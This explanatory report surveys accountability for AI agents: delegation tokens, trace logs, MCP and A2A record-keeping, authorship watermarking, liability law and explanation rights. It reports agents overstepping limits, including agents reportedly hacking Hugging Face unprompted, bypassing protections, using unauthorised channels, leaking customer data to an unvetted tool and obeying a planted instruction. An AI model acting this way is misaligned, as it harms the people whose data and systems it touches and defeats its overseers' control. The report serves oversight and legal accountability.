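A delegation token is a signed statement of what one party allows another to do. South and colleagues proposed such tokens for agents in 2025, combining signatures with limits that software can check. For the delivery, a scheme of this kind might work as follows:

1. The manager's token allows the buying agent to arrange delivery of 40 sofas, spend up to €3,000 and share customers' details with a carrier, until Friday.
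2. The buying agent issues a narrower token to the logistics agent. It covers these sofas, a price of up to €2,500 and the use of customers' details for this delivery only.
3. The logistics agent presents its token to the services it uses, which check the signatures and limits before they act.

Reid and colleagues recommend that each token in a chain of hand-offs grant only permissions that the one before it granted. They also recommend a fresh check before every privileged action. They recommend both measures because language models tend to treat a request from another agent as legitimate.

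With these tokens, an investigator could establish whether anyone had allowed the logistics agent to pass the list on. The tokens would not have stopped the agent, because once it has the addresses as plain text, it can send them to a service that doesn't require a token. According to Nian and colleagues, the tokens that South and colleagues proposed cover only the moment of authorisation. Proving a breach would take both the token, which sets the limit, and a log of the tool call that exceeded it.

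One of the Australian framework's controls would protect the data by giving the agent placeholders such as "customer 17". A separate program substitutes the real details only in messages to approved recipients, so the address checker would have received 40 useless placeholders. If the program also logged each substitution, the shop would have a list of everyone who had received a customer's address.

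### Joining the logs

A web standard called Trace Context already lets software engineers connect events in different systems. The system that starts a job generates a random trace identifier. Every later system copies it into its own log, gives its own step an identifier, and records which step called it. If the shop's request is step 1 of trace 7f3a, the logistics firm logs its tool call as step 2, called by step 1, and the address checker logs step 3, called by step 2. An investigator who searches all three logs for 7f3a can find the three steps and their order.

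A single system that drops the identifier breaks the chain. If each hand-off preserved the identifier 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would survive five hand-offs only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

The identifier is also just a label, so anyone who has seen it can attach it to an unrelated request. It helps an investigator find related entries, but the investigator also needs signatures to show who wrote them and tokens to show who had authority.

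### Withdrawing authority

Permissions can change while an agent is working. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The negotiation takes several days, and the agent checks its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Because the seller is another organisation, the buyer can't simply cancel and has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

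An investigator who looked up the limit a month later would find $10,000 and might conclude that the agent had ignored it. The log therefore needs to record which limit the agent checked, and when.

Within one company, every system can consult the same list of valid permissions. In an open environment, an issuer that revokes a credential has no reliable way to notify everyone who might accept it. Issuers instead make credentials expire quickly. A ten-minute credential can be misused for at most ten minutes after its issuer decides to revoke it, but an agent working for three days would have to renew it 432 times. Reid and colleagues consider short-lived credentials a poor fit for long-running agents and list revocation among the open problems.

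Stopping an agent may leave the agents it started still running. One recommendation is to pass the shutdown signal down the chain and set time limits in case it doesn't arrive.

### What the two main protocols record

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the usual way for an agent to connect to tools and data. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's development kits. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents delegate tasks to each other. In the delivery, the shop's agent might use A2A to reach the logistics agent, which might then use MCP to call the address checker.

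Both protocols define messages, and neither creates an audit trail. MCP's latest version, released in July 2026, changed several things that matter to an investigator, which Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists:

- Requests no longer carry a session identifier, which used to group the messages from one connection. A server that needs to connect several calls has to create its own reference.
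- Clients should identify themselves in every request, but this is a recommendation.
- The specification now documents where to put trace identifiers, so different companies' software can find them in the same place.
- If a connection breaks before the reply arrives, the client has to send the request again under a new number. One intended action can therefore appear in a log as two requests.
- MCP's own logging feature is on its way out. Developers should write to the program's error output or use OpenTelemetry instead.

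The loss of the logging feature is less serious than it sounds. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP, the feature lets a server send log messages to its client. It does not preserve a record for a third party, and it will keep working for at least a year. OpenTelemetry can record much more, but the foundation leaves developers to connect their tool calls to it.

The same release lets companies decide centrally which agents may use which systems, and withdraw that access. In *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, Duraphe welcomes this but criticises the lack of built-in standards for tracing and logging. The criticism still holds even though MCP now has an agreed place for trace identifiers, because a server can follow the specification without saving any of them.

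Google published A2A in April 2025, and Tyk's *A2A protocol* reports that it reached version 1.0 in 2026 under the Linux Foundation. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file listing what it can do and how others should authenticate. Each task has an identifier, so the shop and the logistics firm could match their records of the hand-off. However, the logistics firm is not obliged to attach that identifier to the tool calls that follow.

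This is partly deliberate, as the A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* says agents should be able to work together without access to each other's internals. Competing companies would be unlikely to use the protocol otherwise, but the shop therefore doesn't learn which tools the logistics agent calls. In April, Kurtz and Krawiecka wrote that A2A delegations lacked accountability that anyone could verify cryptographically. According to A2A Protocol's summary of the changes, version 1.0 draws on a published standard for digital signatures. A signed Agent Card could prove which company published it, but not who delegated a particular job.

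With the default settings of both protocols, the companies could save messages but would have no common record of the manager's authority, the choice of tool or the path of the customer list. They would have to agree among themselves on the fields for recording these.

### Recovering authorship without logs

Sometimes the logs are gone and only a finished document remains, to which several agents contributed. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, tested a way to work out which agent wrote which part:

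1. Each agent has a secret key, which slightly shifts its choice of words as it writes.
2. An auditor with a register of all the keys scores every token by how well it fits each agent's pattern.
3. The auditor averages the scores over a sliding window. For agent a and a window of w tokens starting at position t, the average is f(t, a) = (1/w) Σ xⱼ(a), where xⱼ(a) is the score of token j and the sum covers the window.
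4. Where the best-fitting agent changes, the auditor marks a boundary between authors.

With four to six agents, the method assigned between 81.8% and 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. Two language models guessing from the text alone stayed below 33%, while existing watermarks reached up to 84%. Even at 85% accuracy, the method would assign about 150 tokens in a 1,000-token document to the wrong agent, which could include the sentence in dispute.

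A separate experiment used the Who&When dataset to test how accurately the agent at fault for a failed task could be identified. With the agents' names in the transcript, accuracy was between 33% and 54%, depending on the search method. Without the names, it was 21.5% to 24.5% with the hidden signals and at most 4.2% without them. These figures are not comparable with the method's accuracy of over 80% at identifying authors, because finding the agent at fault is a different task.

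The method assumes that all the agents are honest and use it, and that everyone trusts the auditor with the keys. Heavy rewriting erodes the signals, and Nian and colleagues did not test the method against anyone trying to forge or remove them. It would also be little use for tracing the leaked customer list, because the signals depend on the freedom to choose between words, and an agent copying out an address has to reproduce it exactly.

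Even perfectly accurate signals would not answer the investigator's main questions. Suppose they prove that the logistics agent wrote "all addresses verified" in the delivery report. The agent may have been repeating what the address checker returned, so this doesn't show that it caused an error or a leak. The key identifies the agent, but not the person who instructed it or the limits that person set. The order of passages in the document may also differ from the order in which the agents communicated.

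### A joint audit when nobody may see everything

Even if all three companies kept good logs, someone would have to combine them. The logistics firm's records include other clients' deliveries, which it may have promised to keep confidential. The checker's operator may be in another country and has little reason to help. Each company would also prefer to release only the entries that suggest another company was responsible.

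An investigator can misread logs even after joining them. Reid and colleagues warn that different organisations may use the same word for different things. In the shop's log, "authorised" might mean that a manager approved the delivery, while in the logistics firm's log it might mean only that the shop's account was in good standing.

| Approach | What it could add in the delivery case | Main weakness |
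|---|---|---|
| One shared log | The whole chain in one place | Whoever runs it can see every company's business, and one break-in exposes everything |
| Signed logs kept by each company | Records that no company can quietly change after handing over a signed copy | A signed entry can be false, and two companies can leave out the same hand-off |
| An independent auditor | A comparison of all three logs that the companies don't see | The auditor needs the power to demand records, including from the checker's operator |
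| Joint computation on encrypted data | An answer to a narrow question, such as whether the list went to an unapproved recipient | The logs must be honest and use the same fields |

The most practical approach seems to be for each company to keep its own signed logs and open them to an independent auditor after a complaint. This works best if the companies exchange signed receipts at each hand-off. The shop would then hold the logistics firm's receipt for the list and its conditions, so the firm could not delete the request unnoticed or deny having seen the conditions. The auditor would need only the entries for one trace identifier, so the other clients' deliveries could stay private.

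Receipts cover only what passes between companies. When the logistics agent compared several tools and chose one, no outside party was involved who could sign a receipt, so tracing that step depends on the firm's own log.

Joint computation has some precedent. In a 2025 trial by Swift, the bank messaging network, 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns rather than customer data. But settling a dispute is harder than finding a general pattern, because a few bad records may hardly affect the pattern but could determine who is blamed.

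All four approaches need the organisations to agree on terms before anything goes wrong. The shop can write these terms into its contract with the logistics firm and require the firm to use only tools whose operators accept them too. Without such a clause, the chain of receipts would end one step before the leak.

### When no single agent caused the harm

Even a complete, honest record may not identify a single agent as the cause of a harm. A natural test is whether the harm would have happened without a given step. In the case of the leaked list, the fraudsters could not have phoned anyone if the buying agent had left out the phone numbers, if the logistics agent had used an approved tool, or if the operator had protected its server, so all three failures count as causes under this test. Choosing between them requires knowing what each party was supposed to do, and which party should pay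 compensation is a legal question.

In other cases, the test finds no cause. Suppose three agents each publish one harmless-looking fact about a customer, and any two of the facts are enough to identify the customer. Removing any one agent still leaves two identifying facts, so the test counts none of the three agents as a cause. The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, would assign each agent a third of the responsibility. That is a reasonable way to divide costs, but it doesn't identify a cause that the test missed.

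Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation. They describe a market in which thousands of shopping agents switch to the cheapest seller at once. The seller raises its price, the agents all switch again, and the market starts to swing. Every agent does what its owner wants, and the outcome can be attributed only to the group.

For harm of this kind, Nian and colleagues suggest reconstructing the network of interactions instead of a single chain. That would help a market's operator decide where to add a delay or a limit. Organisations can settle who answers for the harm by assigning responsibility to roles beforehand, as the Australian framework advises, so that it doesn't depend on finding a decisive step.

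### The cost of making everything traceable

Identifiers that help an investigator can also be used to track people. If a person's shopping agent used one permanent identifier everywhere, a pharmacy, a bookshop and a travel site could combine their logs into a profile of that person. Trace data can also leak. MCP's new conventions include a field called baggage, which carries extra information from one system to the next. If the shop put a customer number there, the address checker might receive it.

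Strong identity systems also give power to whoever issues the credentials. To stop Sybil attacks, Reid and colleagues suggest allowing each person only one root credential. Checking this would probably depend on state documents, phone numbers or bank cards, which some people lack. An issuer with the power to revoke dangerous agents' credentials could also use it against critics or competitors. The central register of agents that China's internet regulator has proposed would make agents easier to look up and give the state the same power.

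Decentralised identifiers reduce dependence on one registry, but people still have to trust someone to confirm who is behind an identifier. A compromise would be to give an agent a different identifier for each counterparty and keep the link to its owner confidential until a court or regulator has grounds to have it disclosed. Car number plates work similarly, since any witness can report a plate but only some authorities can look up the owner. They also show the risk of tracking without identification, because cameras can now follow a plate across a city without anyone looking up a name.

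The case for traceability is strongest where agents act for companies and handle money or other people's data. The logistics firm loses little privacy if its agent is identified, and the customers whose details leaked have a good reason to want that. The case for demanding a verified identity is much weaker when an agent reads a public web page for a private person. Rules could require strong identification only for consequential actions and let trace identifiers expire when the job ends, although a company would still have to keep its own logs long enough for someone to notice the harm.

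## Who is legally responsible when an autonomous agent causes harm?

An AI agent is not a legal person, so nobody can sue, fine or imprison it. Legal responsibility for the harm it causes can fall only on a person or a company. Several are usually involved, and which one has to pay depends on the kind of harm, the country and what the victim can prove. For products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026, a new directive makes proof easier by letting courts presume that a product was defective if its maker withholds evidence.

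### The candidates and the routes to them

*It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an analysis by the US law firm Dickinson Wright, lists four parties that may be responsible: the model's developer, the vendor that built the agent, the business that deployed it and the employee who set it to work. The supplier of a tool can be a fifth. The table applies this list to the furniture delivery in which a logistics firm's agent sent customers' details to an unvetted address checker.

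| Party | In the delivery case | Likely claims | What would be hard to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The company that trained the model behind the logistics agent | Product liability, negligence | That the model was at fault, rather than the software and instructions around it |
| Agent builder | The vendor that gave the model its tools | Product liability, negligence | That a safer design would have prevented the leak |
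| Deployer | The logistics firm | Negligence, data protection law | That the firm should have restricted the agent's choice of tools |
| User | The shop's manager | Negligence | That an ordinary delivery instruction was careless |
| Tool supplier | The address checker's operator | Negligence, data protection law | That the fraudsters got the phone numbers from its server |

A negligence claim concerns what a party did. In *Panel*, a report on a Congressional Internet Caucus discussion, Keith (2026) writes that the claimant generally has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and failed to take reasonable precautions, and that this failure caused a legally recognised injury. A customer would argue that the logistics firm should have limited its agent to vetted tools. The firm could reply that the fraudsters might have bought the same phone number elsewhere.

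Product liability claims concern the product itself, and US courts have only begun to decide whether AI counts as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims against a chatbot company to go ahead, without deciding whether the company was liable.

### Why an AI agent is not an agent in law

In law, an agent is a person who acts for somebody else, the principal, and whose authorised acts bind the principal. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, not as an agent, although AI agents seem to fit the definition. Dickinson Wright point out that companies therefore lose a possible defence. An employer can sometimes avoid liability for an employee who was pursuing their own business, but a company can't make that argument about a tool.

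In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that its website chatbot was responsible for giving a customer wrong information about fares. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline responsible for what the chatbot had written. The case is only a rough guide to agents, because the chatbot gave information and took no action.

Dickinson Wright concludes from such cases that whoever uses a tool is responsible for what it does. This is a fair summary for an agent's statements and purchases, but it is too broad for accidents. A driver whose brakes fail without warning was using the car, yet may not have been negligent. Treating an agent as a tool makes its acts the user's, but doesn't establish that the user did anything wrong.

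Agency law can also apply to a supplier. The job applicant in *Mobley v. Workday* argued that the company selling the hiring software was the employers' agent, and so could be liable for discrimination. A federal court in California allowed the claim to go ahead.

Contract law is clearer, because nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which an "electronic agent" can form a binding contract even if no human reviewed it. *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes a case in which OpenAI's agent Operator reportedly spent a user's money without authorisation. The seller might be entitled to keep the money, in which case the user would have to recover it from OpenAI. That dispute would depend on a record of what the user had told the agent it could buy.

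Senator Mark Warner formally introduced the AI AGENT Act in July (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). It would add a duty of loyalty, so a shopping agent would have to act in the consumer's interests and not, for example, a platform's. Goodman (2026) observes in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* that this duty requires consumers to be able to understand what their agents do, and that this ability and the other prerequisites are not yet in place.

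### When an agent breaks into a computer

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. Victims who lose at least $5,000 can also sue under it. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July without anyone at the company telling them to.

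Lawyers disagree about whether this protects the company. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the reports on the attack would read like a criminal indictment with a confession if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent". Leonard Bailey, former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, would not pursue a CFAA charge under the current statute. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, thinks only the company involved in the first such incident could plead ignorance, because everyone now knows what agents can do.

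Kajunju's argument seems stronger for negligence than for the CFAA. A company that knows agents sometimes hack has good reason to take precautions, but it may not know that one of its agents is accessing a particular server without permission. If the agent writes in its chain of thought that it lacks permission and continues anyway, the text is not evidence that any employee knew, unless somebody read it or received an alert about it.

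A court may soon have to consider this question. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, has sued OpenAI under California's computer-crime statute, and OpenAI is contesting the suit.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill on 1 October 2026 that would lower the mental state required. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes its main provisions:

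- The CFAA would apply to an operator who knowingly runs an AI agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking.
- A developer would be criminally and civilly liable for failing to put reasonable safeguards in place when it knew, or had reason to know, that the agent could hack.
- The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to stop operators and developers from committing or attempting hacking offences.

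"Had reason to know" is much easier to prove than intent. Leading developers test their models' hacking abilities before release, so their own results would usually show that they knew. Testing less to avoid such evidence would help a developer little, because a court could still find that it had reason to know from other companies' incidents.

The rule for operators is harder to interpret because recklessness usually means consciously disregarding a serious risk, and the law does not recognise an agent as having a state of mind. In an op-ed quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley wrote of users who "deploy the agents in a reckless way", which attributes the recklessness to a human. On that reading, the important evidence would be what warnings the operator had received and what permissions it gave the agent.

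The bill is not law, and its prospects are uncertain. Krishnan (2026) notes in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that Hawley's position puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House. The bill also covers only hacking, so it would not create liability for the company whose agent emailed the wrong bank details or the bank whose agent rejected the wrong loan applicant.

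### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 replaces rules from 1985 that did not clearly cover software. The new directive defines software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and its preamble treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. Free open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt.

Liability under the directive is strict, so the victim has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, which could include the developer of the model inside an agent. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can be liable too.

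Only individuals can claim, and only for some kinds of damage:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised harm to mental health;
- damage to property, unless the owner used it exclusively for work;
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner did not use for professional purposes.

According to the preamble, a breach of privacy, discrimination or a purely financial loss does not by itself create liability. The emailed bank details, the rejected loan and the leaked customer list therefore seem to fall outside the directive, unless they led to something like a medically recognised injury. The recipient of the bank details would not have a claim in any case, but the second person on the account could seek compensation under the GDPR for unlawful processing of personal data. A company that has broken the GDPR's rules escapes liability only if it proves it was not in any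 way responsible for the event that caused the damage.

### How the directive makes records decisive

Suppose a consumer's agent is tidying a home computer and permanently deletes twenty years of family photographs. The owner says the request was to remove duplicates, and sues the agent's manufacturer. The case could proceed as follows:

1. The owner presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, such as the empty folder and the agent's closing message.
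2. The court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. It has to protect trade secrets, and can require the manufacturer to present the material in an understandable form.
3. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the agent was defective.
4. If the manufacturer complies but the case is still excessively difficult to prove because of its technical complexity, the owner may need to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, was likely. The court then presumes it.
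5. The manufacturer can rebut either presumption with evidence.

The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage. Once the AI Act's logging duty applies, a high-risk AI system without the required logs might meet the first condition, but the claimant would have to persuade the court that the duty is meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.

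A full transcript could help either side, since it might show that the owner told the agent to empty the folder or that the agent misread the request and ignored an error message. A manufacturer that keeps poor records has little evidence to rebut a presumption, so manufacturers have a financial reason to keep better records than the AI Act requires.

This incentive has two gaps. First, the duty to disclose covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, so a manufacturer that never recorded the run has nothing to withhold. It would then face only the presumption for excessively difficult cases, which applies only if the claimant shows that a defect was likely. Second, the directive addresses disclosure by the defendant, but the transcript is often held by a deployer that is not liable as a manufacturer. The claimant would need to use national court rules to obtain the deployer's copy.

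### When the directive applies

The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An agent sold earlier stays under the old rules, although a substantial modification can make it a new product. As with the AI Act's transition period, a court would have to decide whether replacing the underlying model counts as a substantial modification.

Member states also have until the same date to pass national laws that put the directive into effect. Germany's government approved a bill in December 2025. If a country misses the deadline, a victim there generally can't rely on the directive against a private company. The victim would have to sue under existing national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as possible.

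A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, was meant to help people whose claims depend on proving fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that the defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The European Commission proposed it in 2022, announced in February 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement, and later withdrew it. The directive would clearly have helped the rejected loan applicant, who now has to rely on discrimination law, data protection law and national rules on fault, which differ between countries.

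### Contracts that move the loss

A company that pays a victim may be able to recover the money from its supplier, depending largely on their contract. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest AI providers, which it doesn't name, has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

Such a term binds the customer who accepted it but not an injured outsider, and the Product Liability Directive forbids manufacturers from using contracts to limit their liability to victims. The terms therefore mostly determine which company ultimately bears the loss. If the logistics firm compensated the customers whose details leaked, it might recover nothing from the provider, even if the provider's model had chosen the address checker for a foolish reason.

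Larger customers can negotiate their contracts. Mayer Brown's *Contracting To Address Agentic AI Governance* (2026) suggests giving each agent an "authorized action profile", which lists its purpose, the systems it can use, the actions that need approval and those it must never take. The contract can treat any action outside the profile as a breach and require logs that show whether the agent stayed within it. A program could then check compliance, provided the log has the right fields. In the delivery case, a profile limited to approved tools would have made the call to the address checker a clear breach, but the contract would still have to specify whether the vendor or the firm that configured the agent was in breach.

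Bills in the US Senate would restrict one-sided terms. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, has a title on "unconscionable liability limitations". It would also let some deployers ask a court to dismiss the claim against them if the developer is available and solvent, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. A later proposal that the firm describes would make developers and deployers jointly liable when both contributed to a harm, so a victim could recover the full amount from either.

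### The UK regulator's enquiries

UK data protection law already applies to agents that handle personal data. In October 2026 the regulator, the Information Commission's Office (ICO), said it had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent testing and deployment of agents. It mentioned reports that agents had bypassed protections, used unauthorised communication channels and accessed outside systems such as Hugging Face's. The ICO also contacted several developers and their testing partners to find out what risk assessments and safeguards they had in place at the time.

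The enquiries are continuing, and the ICO has not announced that anyone broke the law. The enquiries cover agents that are still being tested, which the EU's AI Act largely excludes. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that an agent's autonomy does not excuse a company's poor compliance.

At the same time, the ICO opened a six-week call for evidence on agents. It covers who counts as the controller, the party that decides why and how personal data is used and has most of the legal duties. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that some developers accept this role only for initial development, maintenance and security, and leave the rest to others. The ICO replies that organisations should interpret the term broadly, and that whoever sets an agent's permissions and access controls may be a controller. In the email case, that could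 make the agent's vendor responsible alongside the company that used it.

The ICO also suggests registering each agent to an owner, with a set purpose and permissions, and points to logging as a way to reconstruct unexpected behaviour. *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (Rijo, 2026) lists tamper-evident logs and six-part agent identifiers among the subjects on which the ICO requested evidence. These are not yet rules; the call for evidence closed on 20 November, and guidance will follow in spring 2027, according to the ICO's *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (Malcolm, 2026).

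### Is existing law enough?

Some lawyers think courts can assign responsibility under existing law, because a company always builds the agent and somebody always deploys it. "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company," Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, said at the discussion Keith reported. Courts already decide who pays when a machine fails or an employee causes an accident, without needing a theory of the machine's mind.

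Others reply that the usual legal tests were designed for simpler events. Negligence depends on what a reasonable party could foresee, hacking offences mostly depend on intent, and nearly every claim depends on causation. The panellists accepted that liability is harder to establish when several parties have modified an open model or when nobody intended the harm. It is also harder to establish when many agents interact, since each agent may behave acceptably on its own.

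In a hypothetical case designed to favour the sceptics, three companies sell agents that save households money on electricity. One controls heat pumps, one car chargers and one home batteries. On a cold night, all three agents respond to the same price, which updates every five minutes, and their responses make the price swing up and down. A heat pump switches on and off dozens of times until a part overheats and starts a fire that destroys a family's furniture. Each company had tested its own agent carefully, but no company or researcher had described this pattern before.

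A negligence claim would probably fail. Courts often require only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, so the family could argue that any company controlling a heat pump should guard against overheating. But if no reasonable test would have revealed the danger, the company took reasonable care.

The EU directive gives the family a better chance. They could claim against the maker of the heat-pump agent without proving carelessness, and argue that people are entitled to expect a heating system not to start a fire. Causation is also fairly simple to show, because a limit on switching would have prevented the fire whatever the other agents did. The maker could not reduce its liability to the family by blaming the other two companies.

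The manufacturer's one strong defence would be to prove that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, though member states can restrict this defence. The relevant period includes the time when the manufacturer still controlled the product, for instance through updates. If its logs showed the same rapid switching in other homes a month earlier, the defence would probably fail.

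The claims against the other two companies are much weaker. If the price would have kept swinging with either the chargers or the batteries removed, neither was a necessary cause. If the only result had been higher electricity bills, the directive would not cover even the claim against the heat-pump agent's maker, and ordinary negligence law rarely compensates purely financial losses.

Existing law therefore handles physical harm by an agent to a consumer in the EU better than the sceptics suggest, mainly because strict liability does not depend on the defendant's foresight. The sceptics are more convincing on financial harm spread across many agents, and on crimes that require intent. The family would also have a weaker case in the United States, where claims about a product's design commonly depend on foreseeable risks.

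Foreseeability may also become easier to prove. Hawthorne (2026) notes in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* that leaders of AI companies have said even the most sophisticated safeguards may not stop agents from taking unauthorised actions that harm others. A company whose executives say this in public will find it hard to argue that such harm was unforeseeable. But a negligence claim must also show which precaution the company should have taken, and a general warning does not establish that.

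Mandatory insurance would avoid some of these questions. Keith's panel discussed a scheme modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on insurance for nuclear accidents. A common fund could pay the family before anyone worked out which agent was to blame, although somebody would still have to decide how much each company should contribute.

### What a court would need from the records

Each legal question requires different evidence, and better logging would supply much of it. The right-hand column lists the evidence that would still be missing even if the companies cooperated.

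| Question for the court | Records that would help | What research cannot yet supply |
|---|---|---|
| Which product and version acted? | The model version, tools, settings and standing instructions at the time | Practical cryptographic proof for long runs of secret models |
| Did the agent's behaviour cause the harm? | The complete input and transcript, and a preserved copy of the system to rerun | A reliable way to identify the cause of one particular action |
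| Was the design defective? | Test results, earlier failures and data from many runs | Tests that cover interactions with unknown agents |
| Could the defendant have foreseen the harm? | Dated evaluations, alerts and incident reports | Reliable predictions of how large groups of agents will behave |
| What did people at the company know? | Staff messages, approvals, and when someone opened each alert | Little, because this is ordinary evidence about people |
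| Who authorised the action? | Permissions, delegation tokens and records of hand-offs | A way to recover authority that nobody recorded |
| Is the record complete? | Copies held by other parties, such as a mail provider | A general test for actions that left no trace |

Some imperfect evidence is useful in court because claimants in US and English civil cases usually have to show only that something is more likely than not. With the invented rerun figures for the email case, a planted instruction accounted for at least 60% of the disclosures made while it was present, which is just over that threshold. If the agent had disclosed the bank details in 30% of the reruns without the instruction, rather than 20%, the minimum would have been 40%, and the reruns alone would not have been enough.

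Judges are often reluctant to decide a case on a percentage alone. They would also want evidence specific to the disputed run, such as a draft that repeated the planted instruction's wording. A criminal court, which requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, could not convict anyone on a figure of 60%.

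## What can affected people and outside investigators see?

People affected by an agent's decision can often demand an explanation, but they rarely see the agent's transcript. The public sees what developers choose to publish. Outside evaluators see far more, but they have to agree on the terms of access with the company they are evaluating. A court can order further disclosure, but a person must first know whom to sue.

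### The right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then clearly explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. An applicant rejected by the bank's agent could use this right even if a loan officer made the final decision.

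Like the incident-reporting rules, Article 86 seems to have applied formally since August 2026, but the applicant probably can't rely on it until the high-risk rules start in December 2027. The person whose bank details the other agent emailed to a customer could not use it even then, because nobody had made a decision about them.

The GDPR already gives both people some rights. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. A company needs a specific justification for making them, such as explicit consent, and the person can usually ask for a human to reconsider. Article 15 lets people obtain a copy of their personal data and, for these decisions, "meaningful information about the logic involved". The company normally has a month to reply.

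In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), the EU Court of Justice explained what this information must include. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used to turn their personal data into the result. Telling the customer how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not.

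The Court also ruled that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally ruled out access in such cases, and the Court found this incompatible with the GDPR.

An agent's whole log would therefore not count as an explanation, although the bank would need it to write one. Earlier rulings give people some access to what a log contains. In *Pankki S* (C-579/21, 2023), the Court held that a bank's customer could learn when and why staff had looked at his data, but not usually which employees had looked. If the same applies when an agent opens a file, the log needs to record a purpose for each lookup. In *Österreichische Post* (C-154/21, 2023), the Court held that people can generally ask for the names of the actual recipients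 of their data. A customer of the furniture shop could use that ruling, but the shop did not know about the address checker and could name only the logistics firm.

The *SCHUFA* ruling (C-634/21, 2023) makes it harder for a company to avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "approve" on every decision. It treats a credit score as an automated decision in its own right if the lender relies heavily on it. If another company's agent calculated what the applicant could afford, and the bank nearly always followed the result, that company might have to give the applicant an explanation too.

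### Explaining a decision made in many steps

Most methods for explaining AI were designed for models that make a single prediction. A typical method estimates how much each input, such as income or existing debt, contributed to the output. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes it as unclear whether such methods still work when success or failure depends on a sequence of decisions.

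Suppose the bank's agent looks up an applicant at the credit bureau and opens the file of another person with the same name. The file shows debts of €30,000. A second agent calculates that the applicant cannot afford the loan, and the bank's agent rejects her. An explanation method applied to the calculation would correctly identify debt as the main factor. The applicant would be told that her debts were too high, when she has none. A useful explanation would have to include where the figure came from and how the agent matched the file to her.

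*From Models to Systems*, a survey of explanations for agents that use tools, argues for explaining the whole system, including which tools it used and how their results influenced its behaviour. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues make a similar case in *Position*, because current methods don't show how failures arise from interactions between components. The researcher Shaina Raza co-wrote *Position*, *From Features to Actions* and the survey behind the explanation packet described below, so the agreement is less broad than it looks. Even so, the credit bureau example suggests that explanations should cover the whole system.

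The Court suggested explaining how different data would have changed the result, which is also harder with an agent. The bank could run the application 100 times with the applicant's real income of €1,900 a month and 100 times with €2,100. If the agent rejected 85 applications at the lower income and 30 at the higher one, the bank could tell her that an extra €200 a month would probably have changed the outcome. But with the higher income, the agent might query a service it did not use in the original run. The log would contain no reply to that query, so the bank would have to contact the live service, whose data may have changed, or invent a reply.

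### The Minimal Explanation Packet

*Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for a standard record of this kind. Its Minimal Explanation Packet collects the evidence about one decision in a single file, from which a company can produce versions for different readers. The table applies the packet's six parts to the email case.

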